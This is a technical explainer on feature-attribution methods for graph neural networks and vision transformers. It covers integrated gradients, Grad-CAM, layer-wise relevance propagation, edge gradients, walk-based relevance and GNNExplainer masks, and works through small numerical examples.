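# Feature-attribution explanations for graph neural networks and vision transformers

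## What is a feature attribution, and which of its assumptions do graphs and image transformers break?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Given the model and one input, an attribution method assigns each part of the input a score meant to reflect how much that part contributed to the output. For a bank's credit model, the parts might be income, age and past defaults. For an image classifier, they are usually pixels, and the scores form a heatmap over the picture.

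Researchers developed most standard feature-attribution methods for tabular data and for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image. Graph neural networks (GNNs) instead make predictions about linked data, such as molecules and payment networks, while vision transformers cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Most of these methods still run on both architectures and produce tidy-looking maps, but it is harder to establish whether the maps are meaningful because both architectures violate assumptions that the methods rely on.

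The model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into one number, usually the score for a class. An attribution is a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish this narrow task from causal analysis. In a loan model, for example, a high attribution for income means that the output depends heavily on income, relative to some point of comparison, but not that a raise would get the applicant the loan.

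That point of comparison is the baseline, a neutral input $x'$ such as all zeros, an average image or a blurred copy of the picture. Many methods then aim for conservation, also called completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, or in some methods to $f(x)$ itself. This property, called conservation, fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. Against the baseline $(0,0)$, symmetry gives each feature one half. Against the baseline $(1,0)$, only $x_2$ has changed, so it gets everything and $x_1$ gets nothing. Both attributions are valid and add up to 1.

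### The standard methods

The score that takes the least compute is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, often as an absolute value. It measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. Input×gradient multiplies this by the feature's value, giving $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. Both fail when the output has levelled off. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the output has risen by about 0.993 from its value at zero, but both scores are only about 0.034, so the feature looks irrelevant even though it is responsible for the whole output.

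Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example above, it recovers the full 0.993. It satisfies conservation exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, but in practice software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points.

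Grad-CAM is specific to convolutional networks. It takes the grids of activations $A^k$ (feature maps) from the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds them up and discards negative values:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The result is a coarse map, which the software stretches to the size of the image.

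Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backward one layer at a time. In its basic form, unit $i$ in one layer receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

from the units $j$ above it, so that each unit's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they added to its sum. The total stays the same from layer to layer. These families overlap more than their formulas suggest: on a network of ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) without bias terms, a common variant of LRP gives exactly input×gradient. That result does not cover attention layers.

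The remaining methods treat the model as a black box and change the input. Occlusion replaces one part with a neutral value and records how far the output falls. LIME makes many randomly masked copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with more weight on the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the model's score for the masked image. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding feature $i$ over every possible set $S$ of other features:

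$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practitioners approximate it by sampling. The formula also doesn't specify what the model receives in place of the absent features, and that choice can change the scores a great deal.

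### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Nobody has a set of correct attributions to check against, and the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because methods with different baselines compute different quantities, but the disagreement means that users need some standard for judging a map.

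Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap covers the water, even though one that covers the hull would look more convincing. Scoring heatmaps by their overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object therefore measures plausibility. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about graphs: a trained model may have learned different patterns from the ones its designers had in mind, and an explanation has to reflect the patterns the model learned.

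Stability usually means that a small change to the input produces only a small change in the scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on CNNs and transformers, measures it with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the map under slight disturbances of the image. Nerini and colleagues instead use "stability" to mean agreement between repeated runs on an identical input. A method that returned the same map for every image would pass both tests and explain nothing, so stability is useful only if the method is also faithful.

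### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each node has a vector of features, such as the type of atom, and an adjacency matrix $A$ records which pairs of nodes have an edge. The network takes as input both $A$ and the feature matrix $X$, which collects the node vectors.

Most GNNs work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the scheme its general form and showed that at least eight existing models fit it. At step $t$ each node $v$ has a vector $h_v^t$, which starts out as its features. The network then computes

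$$\mu_{u \to v} = M_t(h_v^t, h_u^t, e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t, \sum_{u \in N(v)} \mu_{u \to v}\Big)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. The learned function $M_t$ builds a message $\mu_{u \to v}$ from each neighbour $u$, using any features $e_{uv}$ of the edge. The messages are summed, and $U_t$ combines the result with the node's old vector. The order of the neighbours doesn't affect the sum. In the widely used graph convolutional network (GCN), the message is the neighbour's vector times a fixed weight, $1/\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$, where $\deg$ counts a node's edges. The GCN then multiplies the sum by a learned matrix and applies a ReLU to get the new vector.

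GNNs perform three kinds of task. Node prediction assigns a label or number to one node, for example labeling an account as fraudulent. Edge prediction predicts something about a pair of nodes, such as whether they are linked. Graph prediction predicts something about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, and needs a readout function that pools all the node vectors into one.

After $L$ rounds of message passing, a node's vector depends on everything within $L$ steps of it. The computation graph shows this in layers, with a separate copy of each node for each round and every message that feeds the prediction. Suppose three nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C, and a two-layer network predicts a label for A. C's features reach A only through B, but B's features reach A by two routes. They can pass to A in the first round and be carried forward by A's own update, or be carried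 forward by B's own update and pass to A in the second round. The edge between A and B carries three relevant messages (B to A twice, A to B once), whereas the edge between B and C carries one. A single score for the edge A–B has to combine those three messages.

### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a language architecture to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector for that place in the sequence. The model also puts a class token at the front of the sequence. This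 token starts from a learned vector, corresponds to no region of the image, and is the only token the classifier uses to make its prediction.

Self-attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector $h_i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ by three learned linear maps. The attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and the output for token $i$, are

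$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

The normalisation in the first formula is the softmax, which makes the weights for each token add up to 1. Implementations also divide the products by a constant. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different maps, and the "Base" model has 12 heads.

Each layer puts attention and a small network, the MLP, in sequence:

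$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

MSA is multi-head attention, and LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector using that vector's own mean and standard deviation. The "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" terms are residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, so a token keeps its old content along with whatever attention brings in. The Base model has 12 such layers.

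### Where the assumptions fail

When computing attributions for a tabular model or a convolutional network, we can usually assume three things. First, the inputs form a fixed list, so "feature 7" always means the same thing. Second, we can blank out part of the input without otherwise disturbing the model. Third, a position in an inner feature map still corresponds to the same position in the input.

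Graphs have no fixed list of features because they differ in size and their nodes come in no particular order. "Node 7" in one molecule doesn't correspond to "node 7" in another. It is also unclear which parts of a graph should receive scores. Candidates include a feature of one node, a whole node, an edge, a connected group, or a route through the computation graph, and even a missing edge is information. Nerini and colleagues score edges and node features separately for this reason. Vision transformers depart less from the assumption of a fixed list. Their input is still a grid of pixels, but the model works on patches, and each token combines a patch's content with its position. The class token, which is used to make the prediction, corresponds to no location in the image. Sarpong and Commey warn that scores for pixels, patches and larger regions are not comparable unless the researcher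 states how they map onto each other.

Blanking out an input can mislead even in tabular data. If two columns always agree, changing one creates a case absent from the training data, where the model's output is unreliable. In the early layers of a convolutional network, a grey square at least affects only the units whose windows cover it. In a GCN, deleting an edge also changes the weights on other edges, because those depend on the nodes' degrees. If a node has four neighbours, each with no other edge, each message has weight $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. Removing one edge raises the other three weights to $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58, so the measured effect combines the loss of one message with a 15 per cent increase in the others. The altered graph may also be impossible, such as a molecule with a bond missing. In a transformer, a grey patch still produces a token with a key, a value and a position,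 and that token still receives a share of every token's attention. Dropping the token makes the softmax redistribute its share, much as deleting an edge raises the other weights in the GCN. With four tokens at equal weight, the remaining three go from 0.25 to 0.33.

Grad-CAM depends on inner feature maps lining up with the input. In a CNN, each cell of the last feature map comes from a window around the matching spot in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the self-attention layers in their vision transformer are global, so a patch token can take in information from anywhere in the image from the first layer onward. The class token creates another problem. Nishankar and colleagues explain that the classifier ignores the patch tokens leaving the last layer, so these tokens receive no gradient and Grad-CAM would have none to use at its usual place. They instead apply it one step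 earlier, at the input normalisation of the last block. Five newer designs in their benchmark, including Swin, have no class token and end in a spatial map, as CNNs do, so a fix for the original model may not work for them.

Graph networks mix their inputs too, and on purpose. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), which introduced the GCN, describes hidden vectors that encode local graph structure along with node features. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) writes out the two-layer version:

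$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X \Theta^{(0)})\,\Theta^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, weighted by node degree and with each node counted as its own neighbour, and the $\Theta$ are learned. Without the ReLU, the network multiplies the features by $\hat{A}^2$, whose entry for nodes $v$ and $w$ is $\sum_u \hat{A}_{vu}\hat{A}_{uw}$, a sum over every two-step walk between them. A score for a node's final vector therefore applies to a blend of its neighbourhood, and scoring the inputs themselves requires undoing the blending.

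### Attention as message passing

The failures are similar because the two architectures have nearly the same core. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, compares their equations. A transformer layer can be written as a GNN layer in which every token is a node and every pair is connected. The message from token $j$ to token $i$ is $w_{ij} v_j$, the layer sums these messages, and the residual connection, normalisation and MLP serve as the update. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (2025) also treats the attention matrix as an adjacency matrix, and *X-LogSMask* (2026) states the correspondence as a theorem. Restricting the sum to a node's actual neighbours gives a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to put on each neighbour.

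In a GNN, the edges come from the data, and most pairs of nodes have none. This narrows the search for an explanation, because anything outside the computation graph cannot have affected the prediction. A vision transformer doesn't narrow the search this way, because every token can attend to every other. With 197 tokens and 12 layers, a patch can reach the final class token through $197^{11}$ different sequences of tokens, more than $10^{25}$, without counting the separate heads. No method can list them all, so methods that propagate credit backward through the model have to summarise them.

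Attention weights also depend on the input, whereas a GCN's weights depend only on the graph. Each message $w_{ij} v_j$ in a transformer is therefore a product of two quantities that both vary with the image. This is the same problem as with $x_1 x_2$, because conservation fixes the total credit but not how to split it between the weight and the value. A GCN has the same problem if edges count as parts, since a message is an edge weight times a neighbour's vector. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, gives half to each factor. This split matches the zero-baseline answer in the toy example, and both are conventions.

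## How is a graph network's prediction traced back to features, edges and walks?

Methods that explain a graph network's prediction usually assign scores to node features, nodes, edges, subgraphs or walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, along which information passes from the input to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it causes genetic mutations. A high score for a nitrogen atom doesn't show whether the model responded to the nitrogen itself or to the group of atoms around it. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) compared scores for single atoms with scores for sets of atoms on such a molecule. Only the scores for sets showed that combinations such as nitrogen with oxygen contributed jointly. This fits the chemistry, because a nitro group next to an aromatic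 carbon ring is a known sign of mutagenicity.

### Splitting the output into walks

A network small enough to compute by hand shows how the scores for different units relate. Three nodes form a path, a–b–c, and have one feature each, with values 1, 2 and −1. In each of the network's two layers, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own, with all weights equal to 1 and no ReLU. Counting a node as its own neighbour in this way is called a self-loop. After the first layer, the values are 3, 2 and 1. In the second layer, c adds b's 2 to its own 1, so the output at c is 3.

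Five walks of two steps end at c:

| Walk | Contribution | Times it crosses the edge b–c |
|---|---|---|
| a → b → c | 1 | 1 |
| b → b → c | 2 | 1 |
| c → b → c | −1 | 2 |
| b → c → c | 2 | 1 |
| c → c → c | −1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3, so the walks account for the whole output. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, use the same decomposition for any linear GNN that sums its messages over $L$ layers:

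$$z_v = \sum_{j_0, \dots, j_L = v} \Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \omega^{(\ell)}_{j_{\ell-1} j_\ell}\Big)\, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\, x_{j_0}$$

Here $z_v$ is the output at node $v$, $\omega^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$ in layer $\ell$ (1 if the edge exists, 0 if not), $W^{(\ell)}$ is that layer's learned matrix, and $x_{j_0}$ is the feature vector of the node where the walk starts.

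If the network has ReLU units and we hold their on/off states constant, it is linear apart from any bias terms, and its output still splits into contributions from walks. But removing an edge can change those states, so the decomposition describes the computation that took place and may not predict the effect of editing the graph.

### Scores for features and nodes

In the example, the gradients of the output with respect to the three features are 1, 2 and 2, the number of walks that start at each node. Input×gradient therefore assigns scores of 1, 4 and −2 to a, b and c. Because the network is linear, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same scores. When nodes have many features, each feature gets its own score, and adding up a node's feature scores gives a score for the node.

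Feature scores help show what a model picks up from its nodes. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) tested this by planting a binary feature as a shortcut. Each node of one class had the feature with 95 per cent probability, and every other node had it with 5 per cent. They then retrained the network, computed integrated gradients for ten varied nodes per class, and averaged the absolute scores. The planted feature ranked in the top three for its class in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and first in nine. However, absolute scores do not show whether a feature counted for or against the class. Also, because the baseline is zero, a feature whose value is 0 gets a score of 0 even if the model relies on its absence.

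Node scores have a different weakness in that they may reflect only a node's role in the first layer, as Schnake, Eberle and colleagues point out in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020). If b's feature were 0, its score would be 0, even though a's contribution could reach c only through b. The scores also don't distinguish a node that matters by itself from one that matters because of its connections.

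Early work on graphs mostly produced node scores. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) adapted several methods from image networks, including gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM scores each node by the entries of its final vector, weighted by how much the classifier relies on each entry. These scores have the blending problem described earlier. Suppose the three-node network makes a prediction for the whole graph by adding the final values of a, b and c, which are 5, 6 and 3. CAM would give the nodes those scores. But if we trace the total of 14 back to the input features, a gets 5, b gets 14 and c gets −5. Node c gets a positive CAM score only because its final value consists largely of what it received from the other nodes.

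### Edge gradients

An unweighted graph has no obvious number to differentiate for an edge, since the edge is either there or not. The usual solution is to treat each existing edge as a weight $\omega_{ij}$ that happens to equal 1, and to compute

$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \omega_{ij}} \quad \text{at } \omega_{ij} = 1$$

The sign of an attribution score separates evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. He and colleagues trained a one-layer linear network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Edge gradients recovered the correct explanation, with opposite signs for edges to red and blue nodes and values close to zero for edges to grey nodes. In a version with three colours, the negative scores disappeared because the model could learn positive evidence for each colour separately. A lack of negative scores can therefore result from how the model represents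 its classes.

In the three-node example, let $w$ be the weight of the edge b–c, which the network uses in both directions and in both layers. The output at c is then

$$z_c = w(3 - w) + 2w - 1 = 5w - w^2 - 1$$

At $w = 1$ the gradient is $5 - 2w = 3$, but removing the edge (setting $w$ to 0) lowers the output by 4, from 3 to −1. The mismatch comes from the walk c → b → c, which crosses the edge twice and so contributes $-w^2$ to the output. The gradient counts this walk's −1 twice, once per crossing, but removing the edge takes it away only once.

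He and colleagues treat an undirected edge as two directed ones. In the example, the edge from b to c has a gradient of 4 and the edge from c to b has a gradient of −1, and deleting either one alone lowers the output by exactly its gradient. Deleting both lowers the output by 4, not by their sum, 3. In deeper networks, the gradient can differ from the effect of deletion even for a single directed edge, since the walk c → b → c → b crosses the edge from c to b twice. Edge gradients don't satisfy conservation either. In the example, the gradients of all edges and self-loops add up to 6, twice the output, because each walk has two steps and is counted once for each.

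These are input-level attributions, with one score for each edge of the graph. A layerwise attribution instead gives each layer's copy of an edge its own weight and score. In the second layer of the example, the edge from b to c scores 2 and c's self-loop scores 1. In the first layer, the five messages that affect the prediction score 1, 2, −1, 2 and −1. Each layer's scores add up to 3.

He and colleagues prove that this holds for every linear GNN. They also prove that each layerwise gradient equals the change in output from layerwise occlusion, which removes only that layer's copy of the edge. This is because a walk uses exactly one edge in each layer, so the output is a linear function of any single layer's weights. The result extends to removing several edges from the same layer, which changes the output by the sum of their scores.

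This result relies on layerwise removal, which has no counterpart in the data. A bond cannot be deleted from a molecule for only the second round of message passing. A chemist who wants to know how a bond affects the prediction needs the input-level attribution, which includes interactions between repeated crossings of that bond. Layerwise scores are more useful for finding out when in the computation a message mattered.

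The proof also doesn't cover networks with ReLU units. He and colleagues extend part of it by assuming that every ReLU is on with the same probability, independently of the others, which makes the network behave like a linear one on average. Nothing in training makes a network satisfy that assumption, so the experiments matter more. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on a synthetic infection task, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion remained very similar in every layer. He and colleagues also compared the two on eight real datasets, using three architectures with one to five layers, and consider the results a confirmation.

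Input-level gradients are less dependable. The researchers lowered edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and checked whether the gradient changed sign. It did for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, but for almost all edges in graph classification. The gradient at 1 is therefore weak evidence of what removing an edge would do for graph classification. The signs matter for other methods too, because GNNExplainer, which learns an edge mask, largely follows them.

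### Relevance along walks

Schnake and colleagues make the walk itself the unit of explanation. Their simpler method, GNN-GI, applies input×gradient repeatedly, one layer at a time, along a chosen walk. In a ReLU network without biases, the resulting scores add up to the output. With biases they no longer do, and in deep networks the gradients become noisy. GNN-LRP therefore replaces each gradient step with a step of layer-wise relevance propagation. For a GCN the rule is

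$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\, R_{kL\dots}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

Capital letters stand for the nodes on the walk, in order, and lowercase letters stand for neurons, the individual entries of a node's vector. The edge from $J$ to $K$ has weight $\lambda_{JK}$, neuron $j$ has activation $h_j$, and the user chooses the value of $\gamma$.

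The procedure starts with the relevance of the neurons in the walk's last node. It divides each neuron's relevance among all the neurons in neighbouring nodes, in proportion to their contributions, and keeps only the portion that goes to the node before it on the walk. It repeats this step from that node, one layer further down, until it reaches the input, where the relevance of the remaining neurons adds up to the walk's score. For c → b → c in the example, the output of 3 consists of 2 from b and 1 from c, so b receives 2. That 2 consists of 1 from a, 2 from b and −1 from c, so the walk scores −1, as in the table.

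Increasing $\gamma$ gives positive weights more influence. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 has two inputs with activation 1 and weights 3 and −1. With $\gamma = 0$, the inputs receive relevance scores of 3 and −1. With $\gamma = 1$, they receive 2.4 and −0.4. The total is the same, but the large opposing scores shrink, which makes the explanation less noisy. Increasing $\gamma$ also makes evidence against the prediction look weaker, so the size of a negative score partly reflects the user's choice of $\gamma$.

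Walk scores contain more information than node or edge scores. Users can add them up by starting node to get node scores, which with GNN-LRP or GNN-GI match those from the node-based approach of Pope and colleagues. They can also pool walk scores by edge, but they can't recover walk scores from node or edge scores. Walks also show the layer in which information crosses each edge. In the example, b → b → c and b → c → c each bring 2 from b to c, but the first walk crosses the edge b–c in the second layer and the second walk crosses it in the first layer.

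To test whether the extra detail helps, Schnake and colleagues added nodes to an empty graph in the order each explanation recommended and recorded the model's average output as they did so. On an image network that they treated as a graph of positions, GNN-LRP scored 14.04, compared with 12.03 for GNN-GI and 13.18 for node scores from ordinary LRP. On a sentiment model, GNNExplainer scored slightly higher than GNN-LRP, 20.23 to 20.05, so their claim that GNN-LRP is systematically the best method in their benchmark is slightly too strong.

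### Making walks affordable

GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. If every node has five neighbours, counting itself, 125 walks lead to a given node in a three-layer network and 78,125 in a seven-layer one. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) estimates that scoring every walk in a four-layer network on a graph of 1,000 nodes would take more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

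Users often need the relevance of a particular subgraph rather than of individual walks. Schnake and colleagues define this as the sum over all walks that stay inside the subgraph. Xiong and colleagues (2022) compute this sum exactly in one backward pass with a method called sGNN-LRP. Many walks share the same steps near the output, so the method adds up relevance over the subgraph's nodes at each layer instead of following each walk separately. For a subgraph $S$ with $|S|$ nodes and a network with $L$ layers, this reduces the computation from the order of $|S|^L$ to $L|S|^2$. With five nodes and seven layers, the time per explanation dropped from 142 seconds to about 10 milliseconds.

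That sum leaves out every walk that steps outside the subgraph. In the example, the sum for {b, c} is 2 because it omits the walk from a. Xiong and colleagues also define a version that multiplies a walk's relevance by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each of its nodes outside the subgraph. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the walk from a counts for half and the subgraph scores 2.5. On synthetic graphs with random surroundings, $\alpha$ near 0 worked best, while on molecules and sentences a larger value sometimes ranked the nodes better. The method beat simpler baselines in six of eight comparisons, but this assumes that the user has found the best $\alpha$ for each method, and they leave the tuning procedure to future work.

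sGNN-LRP scores a subgraph that the user supplies. To find the most relevant walks in the first place, the 2023 paper by Xiong and colleagues introduces AMP-ave. It works backward from the output and, for each node in a layer, keeps only the best continuation toward the output. This is a standard way of finding the most probable sequence in a chain of random events, but relevance breaks one of its assumptions. A node has many neurons, and the best continuation for a walk can depend on which of them the walk feeds. AMP-ave ignores this dependence and ranks continuations by their total over the node's neurons, which is safe if a node's neurons pass relevance back in similar proportions.

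To measure the error, Xiong and colleagues ran an exhaustive search on ten graphs from each of four datasets. AMP-ave found most of the true top-ranked walks when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2, but its accuracy was low at $\gamma = 0$. No theorem bounds the error. On the graph of 1,000 nodes, AMP-ave found the top walk in 0.14 seconds and the top 1,000 in 86 seconds. That graph simulated an epidemic, and the network had to predict who would be infected after four steps. The five highest-scoring walks included the actual chain of infection 94 per cent of the time. This result compares the explanation with the simulation, not with the network, but the network had probably learned the real pattern, because its accuracy of 82.5 per cent was close to the best possible 83.1 per cent.

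He and colleagues propose a search that also keeps one continuation per node but ranks the continuations using the node's actual activations. On a similar infection task, it recovered 99.07 per cent of the true paths, against 91.12 per cent for AMP-ave, in about the same time. The comparison used gradients, which correspond to $\gamma = 0$, where AMP-ave is known to do badly. The gap may therefore be smaller at the settings Schnake and colleagues recommend.

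He and colleagues also describe their search as exact, but their published algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three walks contribute (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2) to a node with two neurons. One continuation uses only the first neuron and another uses only the second, which can happen when different ReLU units are off in the nodes above. The node's total activation is (3, 4), so the search keeps the continuation that uses the second neuron. The best walk it can then return scores 2, although the best walk overall scores 3.

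*GOAt* (Graph Output Attribution; Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search by returning to scores for edges and features. It writes the output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among its factors. In the paper's worked example, every edge has the value 1 and the output is a sum of three products, each with three edges as factors. An edge that appears in two products, worth 10 and 8, gets a third of each, $10/3 + 8/3 = 6$. The argument for an equal split is that the product becomes zero if any one factor is missing. Shapley values with a zero baseline divide a product in the same way. In the three-node network, the directed edge from b to c would get 4/3, a third of the combined score of the four walks that cross it, and the rest would go to the other edges and the features. He and colleagues show that the products are walks between individual neurons, scored as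 in GNN-GI, so GOAt in effect computes walk scores and then divides them among edges and features.

Unlike edge gradients, GOAt's scores satisfy conservation. Lu and colleagues also subtract the credit from neurons that biases alone would activate. GOAt's weak point is its treatment of ReLU units, whose on/off states it also counts as factors. In a GCN with three message-passing layers and a two-layer classifier, the eight factors in a typical product are three edge weights, one feature and four on/off states, so half of the credit initially goes to the states. GOAt then divides each state's share equally among the node's non-zero features and all the edges within reach, regardless of how much each contributed to switching the unit on. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this step is approximate.

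## How do masking and search methods choose the important part of a graph?

Gradients and relevance propagation divide up an output the network has already computed. Masking and search methods instead change the graph, rerun the network, and look for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. They present this part, the explanation subgraph, as the reason for the prediction. A graph with 30 edges has $2^{30}$ possible sets of edges, more than a billion, so every method needs a way to avoid trying them all.

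### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, turned the search into an optimisation problem. To explain a prediction $Y$, they look for the subgraph $G_S$ of the computation graph that has the highest mutual information with it:

$$\max_{G_S} \; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the network's class probabilities. $H(Y)$ is constant because the network is already trained, so the task is to find the subgraph that gives the least uncertain prediction. This objective alone would also allow a subgraph that gives a confident prediction of a different class. In practice, Ying and colleagues avoid this by optimising a loss that uses the probability of one chosen class, normally the one the network predicted.

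To avoid testing subgraphs one by one, GNNExplainer learns an edge mask, with a weight $\omega_{ij} = \sigma(M_{ij})$ between 0 and 1 for each edge. $M_{ij}$ can be any number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes it into that range. The mask multiplies the adjacency matrix $A$, and gradient descent adjusts $M$ over 100 to 300 steps to minimise

$$-\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{ij} \omega_{ij} \;+\; \beta \sum_{ij} \big[-\omega_{ij} \log \omega_{ij} - (1-\omega_{ij}) \log (1-\omega_{ij})\big]$$

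The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model still predicts class $y$ from the masked graph. The $\alpha$ term penalises large explanations. The $\beta$ term is the entropy of the mask, which pushes the weights toward 0 or 1 because it is highest at 0.5 and zero at either end. Some implementations average this entropy over the edges.

Each mask value can also be read as the probability that its edge belongs to the explanation. The loss should then be an average over many random subgraphs, but GNNExplainer runs the network only once, on the average graph. This shortcut is mathematically justified if the loss is a convex function of the edge weights, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks it isn't. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega_1 + \omega_2 - 1)$, so it turns on only when both edges are present. If each edge is independently present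 half the time, the unit's average output is 0.25, but at the average weights of 0.5 its output is 0. Ying and colleagues justify the shortcut by their finding that the optimisation often reaches good explanations anyway. Half-present edges also cause distribution shift, because the network saw none in training.

GNNExplainer learns a second mask, $F$, over the node features. Multiplying features by zero would have the same weakness as a zero baseline, because it reveals nothing about a feature whose value is already zero. GNNExplainer therefore replaces masked features with values drawn at random from the data:

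$$X' = Z + (X - Z) \odot F$$

Where $F$ is 1, the network receives the real feature $X$, and where $F$ is 0 it receives the random draw $Z$.

The last step removes edges with low weights to leave a subgraph. Ying and colleagues set the threshold to reach a preset size, which was 10 on real datasets and the true size of the planted pattern on synthetic ones. Someone explaining an unfamiliar graph would not know the true size. For a node prediction, they then keep the connected piece that contains the node, and for a graph prediction they keep the largest connected piece. If a molecule has two nitro groups far apart, keeping only the largest piece drops one group unless the explanation also includes the bonds between them.

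### What the mask loses

Gradient descent on the cross-entropy moves each edge weight in the direction that makes the chosen class more likely. He et al. used this fact to work out what the finished mask contains. For a linear one-layer network with two classes, they prove that when the loss has no penalty terms, the best subgraph consists of exactly the edges that contribute positively.

Suppose a node has three neighbours, which contribute +2, +0.1 and −1 to its score. With edge weights $\omega_1, \omega_2, \omega_3$, the score is $z = 2\omega_1 + 0.1\omega_2 - \omega_3$ and the probability of the predicted class is $\sigma(z)$.

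| Contribution | Edge gradient of $z$ | Mask with no penalty | Mask with $\alpha = 0.02$ | Mask for the opposite class, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the mask gives two edges the same score even though one contributes 20 times as much as the other. The edge gradients rank the larger contributor higher. The mask also raises the predicted probability from 0.75 on the full graph to 0.89, so it explains a more confident prediction than the one the network made on the full graph.

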